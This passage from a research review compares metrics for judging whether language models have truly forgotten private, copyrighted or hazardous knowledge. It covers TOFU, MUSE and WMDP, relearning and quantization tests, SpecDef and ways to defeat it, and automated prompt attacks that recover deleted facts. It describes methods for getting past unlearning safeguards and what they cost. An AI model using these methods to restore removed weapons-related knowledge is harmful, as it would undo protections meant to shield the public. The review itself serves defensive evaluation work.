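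A recovery test can fail because the tester chose the wrong method or setting, as with the search on RMU and the gentlest training of TAR, so a failed test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their own test has this limit, since training on some facts might not reveal the others if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model. They also acknowledge that the test can't easily measure a general ability such as coding, because training on some tasks would improve performance on the rest. Evaluators can therefore use recovery tests to reject an unlearning method with confidence, but can approve one only provisionally.

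Deeb and Roger also suggest that safety may not require complete removal, because making the knowledge very hard to reach might be enough. They still prefer removal as a goal because researchers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks.

### Measuring the cost of recovery

If making knowledge hard to reach is enough, evaluators need to know how hard it is to recover. A test of whether recovery is possible gives the same result for a model whose knowledge can be recovered in 20 training steps as for one that takes thousands. Evaluators can distinguish the two by measuring the effort required, in training steps, computing power, or the amount and quality of text that an adversary must find.

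Deeb and Roger point out that such a figure needs a baseline. If a model regains its score after 23 steps, nobody can tell from that number whether the knowledge was hidden or the model learned it afresh. A model that never had the knowledge can provide one:

*relative cost = cost of restoring the knowledge ÷ cost of teaching it to a model that never had it*

A ratio close to 1 would mean that an adversary gained nothing from whatever unlearning left behind. With the filtered model as the baseline, Rosati and colleagues' results give a ratio of 0.18 (23 ÷ 126) for RMU and 0.52 for TAR. These figures are rough because the filtered model differs from Llama-3.1-8B in more than the missing biology. It also started at 40.8%, much closer to the target than RMU did. From RMU's starting point, it would probably have needed more steps, which would make RMU's ratio even lower.

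Knowledge that is hard to recover may still be in the model, because some defenses work by making any further training difficult. Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef leaves a model's outputs almost unchanged but disrupts attempts to train it. They applied it to a model that had already unlearned WMDP's biology material with ELM. In their standard tests, when SpecDef was strong enough, the model broke down before its score recovered, which they count as a success for the defense. But SpecDef would also protect a model that had never undergone unlearning and could answer every question, because it makes retraining harder without removing any knowledge.

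Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands their type of defense can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the resources this takes grow in proportion to the model's size. For a small model with 360 million weights, defeating the strongest version they tried required making the model about ten times as large, and each training step took nearly three times as long. They conclude that such defenses can prevent accidental misuse and deter attackers with little skill or money, but would not stop a government that wanted to develop weapons.

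## Do the two sets of metrics agree on the same models?

The two sets of metrics often give conflicting results for the same model. A model can pass the statistical tests from TOFU and MUSE and still reveal deleted facts when someone rewords the questions, and the method that makes a model forget the most can rank last on privacy. Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments on TOFU's fictitious authors. None of the studies discussed here applies both sets of metrics to models unlearned on WMDP.

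### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on models whose knowledge they controlled, to find out which metrics were reliable. They trained 60 versions of a 1-billion-weight language model. Thirty learned about the 20 authors in TOFU's largest forget set, from the original questions and answers, paraphrases or biographies. The other 30 were given correct facts about only the remaining 180 authors, in some cases mixed with wrong answers about the 20 or biographies of celebrities. This variety made it harder for a metric to do well just because the two groups had trained on different styles of text.

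Faithfulness is the AUC for telling the two groups apart, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. Of the 900 such pairs, a metric with a faithfulness of 0.95 ranks about 855 correctly, and one with 0.79 ranks about 711 correctly.

Robustness concerns what happens to a score when someone interferes with the model. Dorna and colleagues took about 400 models unlearned by eight methods and either compressed them to 4 bits or trained them once more on the whole forget set. They gave a retrained reference model the same extra training. If a higher score means more knowledge, then:

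*relearning robustness = rise in the retrained model's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score*

*quantization robustness = score before compression ÷ score after compression*

Both robustness figures have a maximum of 1. Suppose extra training raises the retrained model's score from 0.1 to 0.3 and the unlearned model's from 0.1 to 0.6. Relearning robustness is the ratio of those gains, 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The unlearned model gained so much faster that it probably still had some of the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness. For each metric, they also excluded models whose scores indicated that they still had the knowledge. The robustness figures therefore show how far to trust a metric when it indicates that unlearning succeeded.

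The table gives results for six of the 12 metrics. The overall score is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if any one part is low.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
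| ROUGE after a simple jailbreak | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Dorna and colleagues define the truth ratio differently from TOFU. They divide the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong answers' probabilities, so a higher value means more knowledge. Probabilities of 0.40 for the right answer and 0.08 for the wrong one, which gave 0.2 by TOFU's formula, give 0.83 by theirs.

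### What the scores mean for a safety evaluator

The truth ratio is the best of the 12 metrics at detecting whether a model has learned about the authors. But its relearning score of 0.43 means that models that passed it tended to regain the facts much faster than the reference model learned them. A safety evaluator could use it to catch failed unlearning, but not to predict whether an adversary with the weights could restore the knowledge.

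Extraction strength has no comparable weakness, so it is the strongest candidate for hazardous-knowledge evaluators to adopt. But like ROUGE, it misses paraphrased answers. ROUGE also ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order.

Min-K% is nearly as faithful as the truth ratio, but its quantization score of 0.48 means that compression roughly doubled the apparent knowledge in a typical model. An operator who compressed an approved model to save money could therefore invalidate the approval. The probability of a paraphrased answer changes only slightly more than it should after relearning, but it often fails to distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that don't. Robustness alone doesn't make a metric useful because, as Dorna and colleagues point out, a metric that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust.

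The jailbreak version of ROUGE is the closest to a safety evaluator's recovery test, because it adds a short phrase that encourages the model to answer. It was slightly more faithful than plain ROUGE but no more robust. One fixed phrase is a very weak attack, so this result is weak evidence about recovery tests in general.

Low robustness does not always mean a metric is flawed, since its score can be correct both before and after a change to the model, as PrivLeak's may have been under compression. Dorna and colleagues still treat the change in score as a flaw because they want the metric to detect knowledge in the weights. That standard is too strict if the adversary can only send queries.

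WMDP's multiple-choice accuracy is not among the 12 metrics, but the truth ratio, its closest relative, has the same weakness under further training.

### Do the rankings hold up?

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) repeated the test with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, using the same forget set and model size. It changed the robustness formulas to penalize both rises and falls in a score, because the originals penalize only rises. Compression can also lower ROUGE by making a model write badly, and the original formula counts that as perfect robustness.

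The truth ratio's faithfulness was again 0.95, and extraction strength again did best among metrics that use only a model's outputs, with an overall score of 0.875. But the truth ratio's relearning score fell to 0.23 and ROUGE's to 0.20, while the quantization score of Min-K%, a membership test, rose from 0.48 to 0.92. The new formula could raise 0.48 to only about 0.65, so the choice of models probably accounts for much of the increase. It is therefore less certain than the 2025 figures suggest that membership tests are fragile under quantization. Both studies found that ROUGE and the truth ratio are weak under relearning.

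The ranking also changes with the type of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compared 13 metrics on a model that takes images as well as text. BLEU, another text-overlap score, ranked first and ROUGE-L second, whereas ROUGE ranked eighth in Dorna and colleagues' test.

Lee, Kim and Jo also propose a metric that combines ideas from both fields. It replaces the original model's activations at one layer with those of another model and measures how much less likely the original model then finds the deleted fact:

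*share erased at a layer = loss with the unlearned model's activations ÷ loss with the retrained model's activations*

The unlearning depth score is a weighted average of these shares, from 0 (the knowledge is intact) to 1 (it is erased as fully as in the retrained model). In one example, a model trained to say it doesn't know had to forget that an author writes historical fiction. At one layer, the retrained model's activations lowered the log-probability of that answer by 1.30 and the unlearned model's by 0.30, so the share erased was 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21. A simpler method based directly on the activations gave 0.80, and the model would have passed.

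The new metric scored 0.97 for faithfulness and 0.90 for relearning, the best combination of the 20, though its inventors also designed the revised formulas. It uses a retrained model to set the scale, but a version without one ranked the 150 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.994. An evaluator could therefore use it to compare methods on WMDP, which has no retrained model, but Lee, Kim and Jo tested it only on TOFU.

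### The method that forgets most does worst on privacy

Dorna and colleagues also ranked the eight unlearning methods. Their forgetting score combines extraction strength, the truth ratio and two similar metrics. Their privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model's results on four membership tests match the retrained model's. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and AltPO trains a model to prefer plausible false answers.

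| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

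Gradient difference ranks last of the eight methods when the ranking includes privacy, but first when privacy is excluded. The retrained model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because it can predict many of the words in a formulaic answer and sometimes guess the content. A privacy evaluator wants an unlearned model to match that score, while a safety evaluator would see no reason to stop there if the subject were a pathogen.

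The conflict is real but smaller than the table suggests. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings for each method and chose the one with the best combination of forgetting and usefulness. They didn't consider privacy when choosing, because measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have. This favored settings that forget too much. When Lee, Kim and Jo did consider privacy, gradient difference scored 0.79 for privacy, NPO 0.88 and AltPO 0.95. How far a developer takes the unlearning may therefore matter more than which of these methods they use.

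Even with privacy included, a method can come close to one ideal but not the other. In Lee, Kim and Jo's results, UNDIAL had the highest unlearning depth score of the eight methods, 0.87, but scored only 0.09 on privacy. It removed the most knowledge from the model's internal activations, but its results on membership tests were still far from the retrained model's.

### High forget quality, easy recovery

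The August 2026 study *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* tested four unlearning methods on TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter model, first with the usual privacy metrics and then with reworded questions. In these prompt-only attacks, a second language model rewrote each of the 40 questions about two deleted authors in eight styles and revised the attempts that failed. An LLM judge rated how much of the reference answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and ratings above 0.2 counted as successful attacks.

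| Model | Forget quality | PrivLeak | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Not reported | Not reported | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | −29.9% | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | −5.4% | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 4.3% | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 29.4% | 72.8% |

SimNPO's forget quality of 0.999 is almost perfect, and its PrivLeak is within MUSE's ±5% range. By both metrics, it is hard to distinguish from a model never trained on the two authors. Yet when asked where one of them was born, it reproduced the deleted answer word for word. A forget quality based on 40 questions is weak evidence, but SimNPO also scored 0.984 on 400 questions after removing 20 authors. The study did not attack the 20-author model.

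The 74.7% figure needs as much caution as the 0.999. A threshold of 0.2 counts slight resemblances as leaks, and the judge sometimes gave high ratings to false answers. For example, one author's parents were a florist and a game developer, but SimNPO's model said they were an architect and a journalist. The judge rated this answer 0.74, presumably because the sentence had the right form. One of the researchers checked ten responses without seeing the ratings and agreed with seven of the automatic verdicts. Two of the three disagreements were false alarms, and the third was a correct answer that scored 0.19, just under the threshold. Ten hand-picked examples can't establish an error rate, but they show that some responses counted as successful recoveries were not.

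*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* reports no attack on a retrained model either. Without this control, nobody can tell how many of the successes came from guessing or lenient judging. The original model's 87.5% is the top of the scale, but the bottom would be a retrained model's score, which is missing. If a retrained model scored 20%, SimNPO would have removed about 19% of the original model's advantage over it. If the retrained model scored 60%, SimNPO would have removed about 47%.

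Reisizadeh and colleagues included a retrained model when they applied leak@k to TOFU. They scored the most revealing answer to each question by whether it implied the correct answer.

| Model | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| RULE, their own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The retrained model scored 0.622 without any knowledge of the authors. Measured from that baseline, NPO's score of 0.745 means it removed just over half of the original model's advantage, although the raw score suggests almost complete failure. RULE scored far below the retrained model, so a privacy evaluator might suspect over-unlearning, while a safety evaluator would probably be pleased. Reworded questions are a different attack from repeated ones, so these figures can't replace the missing control, but they show how large the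 correction might be.

The judge's threshold matters too. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), from which the August study took its method, used a much stricter judge that generally did not count responses rated around 0.8 as leaks. It counted a question as recovered if any of up to 4,220 prompts worked. Its success rates on TOFU were 60% for SimNPO, 36% for NPO, 30% for AltPO and 16.5% for RMU. RMU was the hardest of the four to attack in *REBEL* and the easiest in the August study. The model size, the number of deleted authors and the unlearning settings also differed, so the judge may not be the main cause. But a ranking that reverses between two such similar tests is not a safe basis for choosing a method.

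### Recovery tests in privacy and copyright evaluations

Privacy and copyright metrics have hardly spread to hazardous-knowledge research, but recovery tests are now common in privacy and copyright research. Lynch and colleagues' early tests used the Harry Potter books. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites European data protection law as its motivation and proposes recovery tests for auditing deletion. It applies several prompt attacks and a method that alters activations to models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, TOFU's fictitious authors or real celebrities.

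One study scored the answers with ROUGE, combining a test from safety research with a measure from copyright research. The Harry Potter model scored 0.97 before unlearning, 0.57 after it and 0.78 under the best attack, which recovered about half of the loss. A model trained to decline questions about 30 celebrities rose from 0.46 to 0.81 under attack, slightly above its original 0.79.

ROUGE produces some strange results. Another model in the audit, Phi-3-mini, scored 0.63 on questions about celebrities before unlearning and between 0.70 and 0.77 afterwards, without any attack. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught it more about these people, so the increase probably reflects something else, such as longer answers. The audit also used only 35 questions about Harry Potter and 16 for TOFU's smallest forget set.

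In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) developed an unlearning method for private data and tested it on TOFU with several kinds of reworded questions. The unlearned model gave the exact answer in only 0.1% of cases. A model unlearned with NPO never did, but its responses had an average ROUGE score of 0.27, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that exact matching can miss partial recovery. That may be true in general, but a retrained model scored 0.39 on the original questions, so 0.27 need not mean that any knowledge was left.

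Yu and colleagues' results also show that privacy and copyright metrics can disagree with each other. On Qwen3-4B, their method cut ROUGE to 0.05, far below the retrained model's 0.41, but extraction strength was still 0.47, compared with 0.09 for the retrained model. By extraction strength, the metric that came first in Dorna and colleagues' test, the model had kept a lot of the deleted text. Yu and colleagues rank their method first on this model by a combined forgetting score that leaves extraction strength out.

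### The missing comparison on WMDP

Yu and colleagues ran their recovery tests only on TOFU. For WMDP, they report that cybersecurity accuracy fell from 40.4% to 23.6% and the MMLU score rose slightly. *EvoMU* likewise reports text overlap and PrivLeak for MUSE's news articles but only accuracy for WMDP.

Rybak and colleagues come closest to a full comparison, since they ran the same kind of recovery test on both TOFU and WMDP. They report ROUGE, answer probability and an extraction metric for TOFU, and accuracy and relearning for WMDP. The table gives success rates before and after the automated prompt search, using 100 of WMDP's biology questions.

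| Method | TOFU, original questions | TOFU, after search | WMDP, original questions | WMDP, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0% | 8% | 21% | 31% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 60% | 22% | 33% |
| NPO | 5% | 36% | 25% | 60% |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 1% | 22% | 32% | 93% |

On TOFU, SimNPO scored as forgetting more than NPO on all three standard metrics, but the search recovered more from SimNPO. On WMDP, the two methods left similar accuracy, and further training restored it at a similar rate, yet the search recovered far more from NPO. Rybak and colleagues conclude that resistance to adversarial prompts is a separate property that neither standard scores nor relearning can predict. The 2025 tampering tests found that the two kinds of vulnerability tended to occur together, but this was an average over 65 models, so exceptions like these are possible.

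Gradient difference resisted the search best on both benchmarks but ranked last on Dorna and colleagues' privacy score. This fits the idea that unlearning too much by privacy standards can help safety, though a badly damaged model would also resist the search.

The search favors the attacker because the language model that writes the prompts can see the correct answer. A prompt could therefore contain a hint or steer the tested model toward the right letter. With only four options, steering might work even on a model that knows no biology, and Rybak and colleagues did not run the search on such a model. Their 93% shows that some prompts produce the right answers, but not that someone who didn't already know the answers could find those prompts.

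Reisizadeh and colleagues did not use text overlap on WMDP because they considered ROUGE-L, similarity scores and entailment unsuitable for open-ended, technical answers that often involve reasoning. They compared accuracy with a judge's ratings of written answers, and the two agreed. For RMU, both rose with repeated attempts when sampling was more random. For NPO, accuracy stayed at 26% and the judge found no leaks, but the model wrote gibberish. When given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that more than 90% of the time.

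Results from TOFU may not carry over to hazardous knowledge, since Deeb and Roger found that facts learned by fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts learned in initial training. Relearning scores from TOFU could therefore make some metrics look more trustworthy than they would be on WMDP. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks may not reflect how models learn and unlearn in practice.

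Some of the models needed for a better test already exist. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models could replace Dorna and colleagues' two groups of 30. Evaluators could then measure how well truth ratios, extraction strength and WMDP accuracy each detect hazardous knowledge learned in initial training, and whether a good score on any of them predicts that the knowledge will be hard to recover.
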